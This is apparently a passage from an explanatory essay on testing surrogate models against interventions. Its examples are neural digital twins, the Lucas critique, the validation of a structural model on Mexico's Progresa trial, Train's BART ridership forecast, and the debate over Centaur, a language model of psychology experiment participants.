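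More recent work tests whether a surrogate can predict responses to new kinds of image. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained one network on recordings from several mice watching natural videos. With little further training, the network could predict the responses of neurons in a new mouse. It also predicted responses to artificial stimuli unlike the videos, such as noise and coherent motion. The study combines the withheld-range design with real interventions, since the experimenters chose every stimulus.

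### The same responses from different wiring

All these experiments intervene on the image. They can show that a surrogate has captured how a neuron's response depends on what the animal sees, but they can't show that the surrogate produces the response the way the brain does.

Suppose that neurons A and B always respond equally to an image, and both could send signals to neuron C. In one circuit, C's response is twice A's, while in another it is the sum of A's and B's.

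| Experiment | C = 2A | C = A + B |
|---|---|---|
| An image that drives A and B to 5 | 10 | 10 |
| An image that drives A and B to 8 | 16 | 16 |
| The first image, with A silenced | 0 | 5 |

No image can distinguish these circuits, even one designed to activate C as strongly as possible, because every image changes A and B together. An experimenter has to silence A directly so that A and B no longer change together.

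*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) used recordings from 29,608 neurons in six mice, each shown tens of thousands of natural images. It found that networks with only two convolutional layers, which look for the same patterns all over an image, predicted the responses well. Deeper networks also predict them well, so a network's accuracy in predicting responses to images does not show how many steps the brain takes. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* likewise mentions evidence that networks fitted to neural responses may not capture the order in which areas of the cortex process an image.

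What the foundation model of the mouse visual cortex learned about neurons' responses also helped predict their anatomical types and which of them were connected. But neurons that respond alike may tend to be connected, in which case one could predict connections from responses alone, using a model that doesn't contain them.

### Perturbing the neurons themselves

Neuroscientists can also intervene on single neurons. Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, used light to activate one neuron at a time in the primary visual cortex of awake mice, and recorded the effect on its neighbours while the mice looked at images. The activated neurons were excitatory, meaning they directly excite the cells they connect to. Yet activating them suppressed the surrounding neurons on average, presumably because they excited inhibitory cells too.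 The suppression was strongest in neurons that responded to images similar to those the activated neuron responded to.

Someone who knew only how neurons respond to images might have guessed the opposite, since neurons with similar responses become active together.

Many digital twins can't predict this result, however accurately they predict responses to images. In the network behind the minimodel study, for example, each neuron has its own readout, a set of weights that converts shared image features into a predicted response. The modelled neurons have no connections to one another. If we set one of them to a high value, to imitate Chettih and Harvey's stimulation of a neuron with light, the predicted responses of the others don't change.

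Their results could be used to test a digital twin, although the experiment itself did not test one. A surrogate with connections between its neurons could predict the effect of activating each neuron, and researchers could score those predictions separately from its predictions for images. They would again need a baseline, and the simplest would predict that activating any neuron suppresses all its neighbours by the same average amount. To beat it, a surrogate would have to predict which neighbours are suppressed more than others.

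## Models of human behaviour tested on new policies and altered tasks

Unlike storms and neurons, people can learn about an intervention and change their plans because of it. A model that fits decades of human behaviour may therefore fail when a government introduces a new policy.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave this problem its best-known form in 1976. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote the economic models of the time as

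y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data, and e is random shocks. To compare policies, economists put different values of x into the equation and left F and θ alone. But F and θ summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect, and a new policy changes their expectations.

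Lucas illustrates this with household spending. Suppose people spend 90% of any change in income they expect to last, and none of a change they know is temporary. If lasting changes account for 80% of the variance in income, a line fitted to past data will show spending rising by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for each extra unit of income. The line will forecast well while income keeps varying in the same way. If the government then sends each household a single payment of 100, the line predicts that the household will spend 72 of it, but households save it all because they know it is temporary. If the government promises the same payment every year, they spend 90 of it each year.

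Lucas accepted that the models of the 1970s made good short-term forecasts, but argued that this did not show that their simulations of new policies were accurate. He pointed out that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them for recent errors, which would have been unnecessary if the parameters θ stayed the same.

### Estimating what people want

Economists responded with structural models, which estimate people's preferences and the constraints they face. If a policy changes only the constraints, economists can use the model to predict what people with the same preferences will choose.

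Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, give the example of a family that must send its one child either to school or to work. A working child earns a wage w. The family values school at α + ε pesos, where α is the average across families and ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The child goes to school if α + ε is at least w. If the government pays a subsidy b for attendance, the threshold falls to w − b, so the subsidy has the same effect as lowering the wage by b. Because school is free, researchers cannot observe how families respond to changes in its price, but they can use families' responses to different wages to predict the subsidy's effect.

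For example, suppose half the children attend school in villages where the wage is 8,000 pesos a year, and 69% attend where it is 6,000. These figures imply that α is 8,000 and σ is 4,000. In the villages with the higher wage, a subsidy of 2,000 should therefore raise attendance from 50% to 69%, and a subsidy of 4,000 should raise it to 84%. We can take the 69% from the villages with the lower wage, but the 84% depends on the assumed bell curve.

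Both predictions also assume that wages are unrelated to how much families value school. If families in high-wage villages care more about school, attendance will fall less as wages rise, and the model will underestimate the effect of a subsidy.

### Mexico's school subsidy

Todd and Wolpin tested a much larger model of this kind on Progresa, a Mexican programme that pays poor families whose children attend at least 85% of school days. Monthly payments rose from 70 pesos in grade 3 to 255 for girls and 225 for boys in grade 9. The government chose 320 of 506 rural villages at random to receive the programme from autumn 1998, and the other 186 served as controls.

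In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each existing child will go to school, work or stay at home. The couple takes future years into account. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model on landless families who had not yet received any money, using control families from 1997 and 1998 and treated families from 1997. They then added the subsidy to the treated families' budgets in the model and predicted their children's school attendance in 1998. The table gives their results for children aged 12 to 15.

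| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Attendance with the subsidy, observed | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Attendance in control villages, according to the model | 61.8% | 68.8% |
| Attendance in control villages, observed | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Effect of the subsidy, according to the model | 11.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Effect of the subsidy, measured in the trial | 7.9 to 11.5 points | 3.1 to 6.8 points |

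The measured effects are ranges because Todd and Wolpin calculated them in three ways. They compared treated and control children in 1998, compared treated children before and after the subsidy, and combined the two comparisons.

The model's predictions of attendance with the subsidy are within a percentage point of actual attendance. The abstract of the published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), presents the comparison with the trial as the method of validation. But for boys the close match is partly a coincidence, because the model underestimates how many would attend without the subsidy and overestimates how much the subsidy raises their attendance, and these errors nearly cancel. A prediction of no effect on boys would have been closer than the model's predictions to two of the three measured effects.

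Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that the forecast was better for girls. Their own figures for the predicted effect on boys are lower, at 7.7 to 10.8 points, because they subtract observed attendance from predicted attendance, so the two errors offset each other. The model also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age.

However, the trial measured the effect only roughly, because it compared 262 treated boys with 182 controls. The margin of error was about 8 points, so an effect as large as 12 points is still just compatible with the data. Among all families, including those with land, the measured effect on boys was larger, and was similar to the effect on girls.

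### Why one correct prediction is weak evidence

Randomization makes the treated and control families alike on average, so a large prediction error comes from the model rather than from a difference between the families. Holding back the treated families' results also prevents researchers from adjusting the model until it fits them. But the test checks only a few numbers, which many wrong models can also predict correctly.

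In the example with one child, a rival model in which families respond to officials checking attendance, and not to the money, could also predict a rise from 50% to 69%. If the government doubled the subsidy, attendance would rise to 84% in the original model but stay at 69% in the rival. Progresa could not test this directly because Mexican law did not allow the government to offer eligible families different payment schedules.

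*The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023), a review of the field, describes a rival to Todd and Wolpin's own model. The rival, by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, treats each child separately, leaves out decisions about having children, and uses data from treated families. Both models predict that moving money from the early grades to the later ones would substantially increase older children's attendance. Their agreement makes this prediction more credible, but it also shows that we cannot learn how families make decisions from a model's success on such a question.

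Data from a control group may also lack information that the prediction needs. Suppose a welfare benefit is worth 100 a week to a woman, but the shame of claiming it is as bad for her as losing 120, so she does not claim it. A model fitted to women who were never offered the benefit cannot estimate the shame, so it will predict that she claims. Todd and Wolpin suggest instead fitting such a model to the treated group and using it to predict the behaviour of the control group.

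The purpose of a structural model is to evaluate policies nobody has tried. Todd and Wolpin's model predicts that ending the payments for grades 3 to 5 and raising those for later grades by 43% would increase Progresa's gain in schooling by about a quarter at roughly the same cost. It also predicts that giving families 5,000 pesos a year without conditions would achieve only a fifth of Progresa's gain at nine times the cost. The trial is better evidence for the first prediction because it tested payments for attendance but never unconditional payments.

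The model also assumes that children's wages stay the same. If so many children left work that their wages rose by 25%, the model's predicted gain in schooling would shrink to 85% of its original size for girls and 69% for boys. A trial of only a couple of years may end before wages adjust.

### Forecasting a new railway

Economists had tested a model of choice on a new option decades earlier, when the BART railway opened in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), the economist Daniel McFadden projected half as many passengers as BART did. His lower forecast was at least in the right direction, since the official study *BART's First Five Years* (1979) found that ridership was lower than most people had predicted.

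A more detailed test comes from Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*. Train used a logit model, in which the probability that a commuter chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j).

V_i is a score that depends on the option's cost, travel time, walking time and other features, and on the commuter's circumstances. Train estimated the score's weights from the choices 771 workers made before BART opened, then added BART to the options and predicted the choices of a new sample of workers surveyed after it opened.

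| Journey to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reaching the station by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% |

The model overestimated public transport use by 37%, mostly because it predicted that twelve times as many people would walk to BART as actually did. Train considered three explanations.

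One possible cause is a known weakness of logit models, which assume that a new option takes customers from all the others in proportion to their shares. Suppose two-thirds of commuters drive and one-third take the bus, and a train opens that they regard as identical to the bus. Half the bus passengers should switch, leaving two-thirds of commuters still driving. A logit model predicts that only half will drive, because the train takes drivers as well. In Train's tests, two models without this weakness still overestimated public transport use by 35% and 22%, so the weakness can't be the main cause.

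The second explanation is that people disliked something about walking to BART that the model did not measure and that no earlier way of travelling shared. Models fitted after BART opened supported this. The third is that the estimated walking times to bus stops were too short. Train's data for 1975 came from a plan of the 1980 network, with the extra bus routes removed but the walking times left unchanged. The failure therefore came partly from the model and partly from its inputs.

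Later railway forecasts have often been worse. In 1995, planners expected 16,500 weekday passengers at BART's Millbrae station. Dawid (2017), in *Why was BART's Ridership Forecast for Millbrae Station So Wildly Off-Base?*, reports that the station had 7,000 fourteen years after opening. A report on American rail projects, described in TR News, found that wrong assumptions about population, driving conditions or train service could not explain most cities' errors, which points to the models or to how people used them. Transfers Magazine (2019) notes that error can enter at every stage of a forecast, "either intentionally or accidentally", so a bad forecast does not always mean that the underlying theory of choice is wrong.

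For social policy more broadly, Todd and Wolpin's review reports no consensus on which models to use or which group to hold back from fitting. In the income-support experiments of the 1970s, models fitted to ordinary data somewhat overestimated how much taxes change people's working hours.

### A language model of experimental participants

Each structural model covers one kind of decision. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) tried to build a surrogate for human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each example contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and did, and the model learns to predict the participant's next choice.

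The group held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The table gives the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the participant's choice, so lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
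| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised model in all but one of the familiar experiments.

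In the test with a new story, people chose between magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the training data, but the task had the same structure. Centaur's success shows that it does not depend on the word "spaceship". However, a model that used only earlier choices and rewards would also pass.

The three-option test changes the task structure, but Psych-101 already contained similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The specialised model is also a weak baseline for this test, since guessing among three options would score 1.10. The logical reasoning items came from the American law school admission test. If they had that test's usual five options, guessing would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur did.

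### Removing the instructions

Critics suspected that Centaur relied on patterns in people's choices rather than on the task. If people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, a model that uses only that pattern scores 0.50, about as well as Centaur did on the magic carpet task.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two critiques from 2025, each covering four experiments. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, and Xie and Zhu removed everything except the earlier choices. In both cases, much of the model's accuracy remained. Liu and Ding also tried adversarial instructions. The reasoning is that a person told to do something different will choose differently, so a model that still predicts the original choices can't be following the instructions.

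These tests hold the choices fixed and change only the text around them. However, the people who made the earlier choices had read the instructions. If someone has pressed the same button eight times after winning, an observer can predict the next press without knowing the rules. Good predictions without instructions therefore show that the model didn't need them, not that it doesn't use them when they are present. A better test would give half of a group the original instructions and the rest altered ones, then compare the difference in their behaviour with the difference the model predicts, as Progresa's trial did for the subsidy.

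Centaur's developers had anticipated part of the objection. In one experiment, participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial player with matching statistics. Taking the participant's role, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves but only 35% of the artificial ones, and real participants also predicted the human moves better. This suggests that Centaur uses more than simple statistics, but it doesn't show that Centaur uses the instructions.

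Oh and Gobet removed information more systematically. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − original score),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, a model whose score worsens from 0.45 to 0.49 keeps 0.20/0.24, or about 84%, of its advantage.

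| What the model still receives | Advantage retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices and the layout of each trial, with vague words for what people saw and won | −12% |
| Past choices and a list of the possible answers | −26% |

The small loss without instructions is consistent with Liu and Ding's result. But when "a small white triangle" was replaced with "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models rely on what participants saw and the feedback they received, and that past choices alone are not enough. Xie and Zhu's result held on two tasks that both studies had used, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

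The first part of this conclusion seems right, but the drop probably makes past choices look less informative than they are. A model that lacked information could still score at chance by guessing. These models scored below chance, which means they made confident predictions that were wrong, perhaps because the vague text was unlike anything in their training. A separate model trained only on past choices would be a fairer baseline.

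The group also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the predictions in a task where each trial was independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer. The models therefore responded to order where it mattered, although there was only one task of each type.

### Choices made without a person to follow

When Centaur predicts a participant's next choice, it sees what the participant did up to that point. When it makes all the choices itself, its errors can build up, as they did when networks predicted orbits from their own earlier predictions. Binz and colleagues regard having the model make every choice as a much stronger test. In their simulations, Centaur explored about as much as people do in a task with two options, and it reproduced the mixture of strategies that people use in the two-step task (the one with spaceships or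 carpets). *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that the two-step task has no objectively correct answers to score, because the chances of reward keep changing, so Centaur and people have to be compared by their strategies.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less favourable results for Centaur. In two tasks, including the same exploration task, Centaur predicted people's choices well but did not behave like a person when it made its own. The researchers also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. In this test, people work out a rule for sorting cards and must notice when it changes. A specialised model did better than Centaur at both predicting and generating choices. Centaur kept following old rules, and lost track of correct ones, much more often than people do.

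Oh and Gobet found similar results for unfamiliar experiments. All fourteen of their fine-tuned models beat the study's best ordinary language model on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on eighteen new ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their copy of Centaur on the familiar experiments, but larger models did better on the new ones.

Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that its developers toned down their claim to have a unified model of cognition when they published the work. Oh and Gobet propose a more limited use for such a model, which is to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable within familiar experiments. If a psychological theory predicts much less than that, it is missing something, though the language model doesn't show what.
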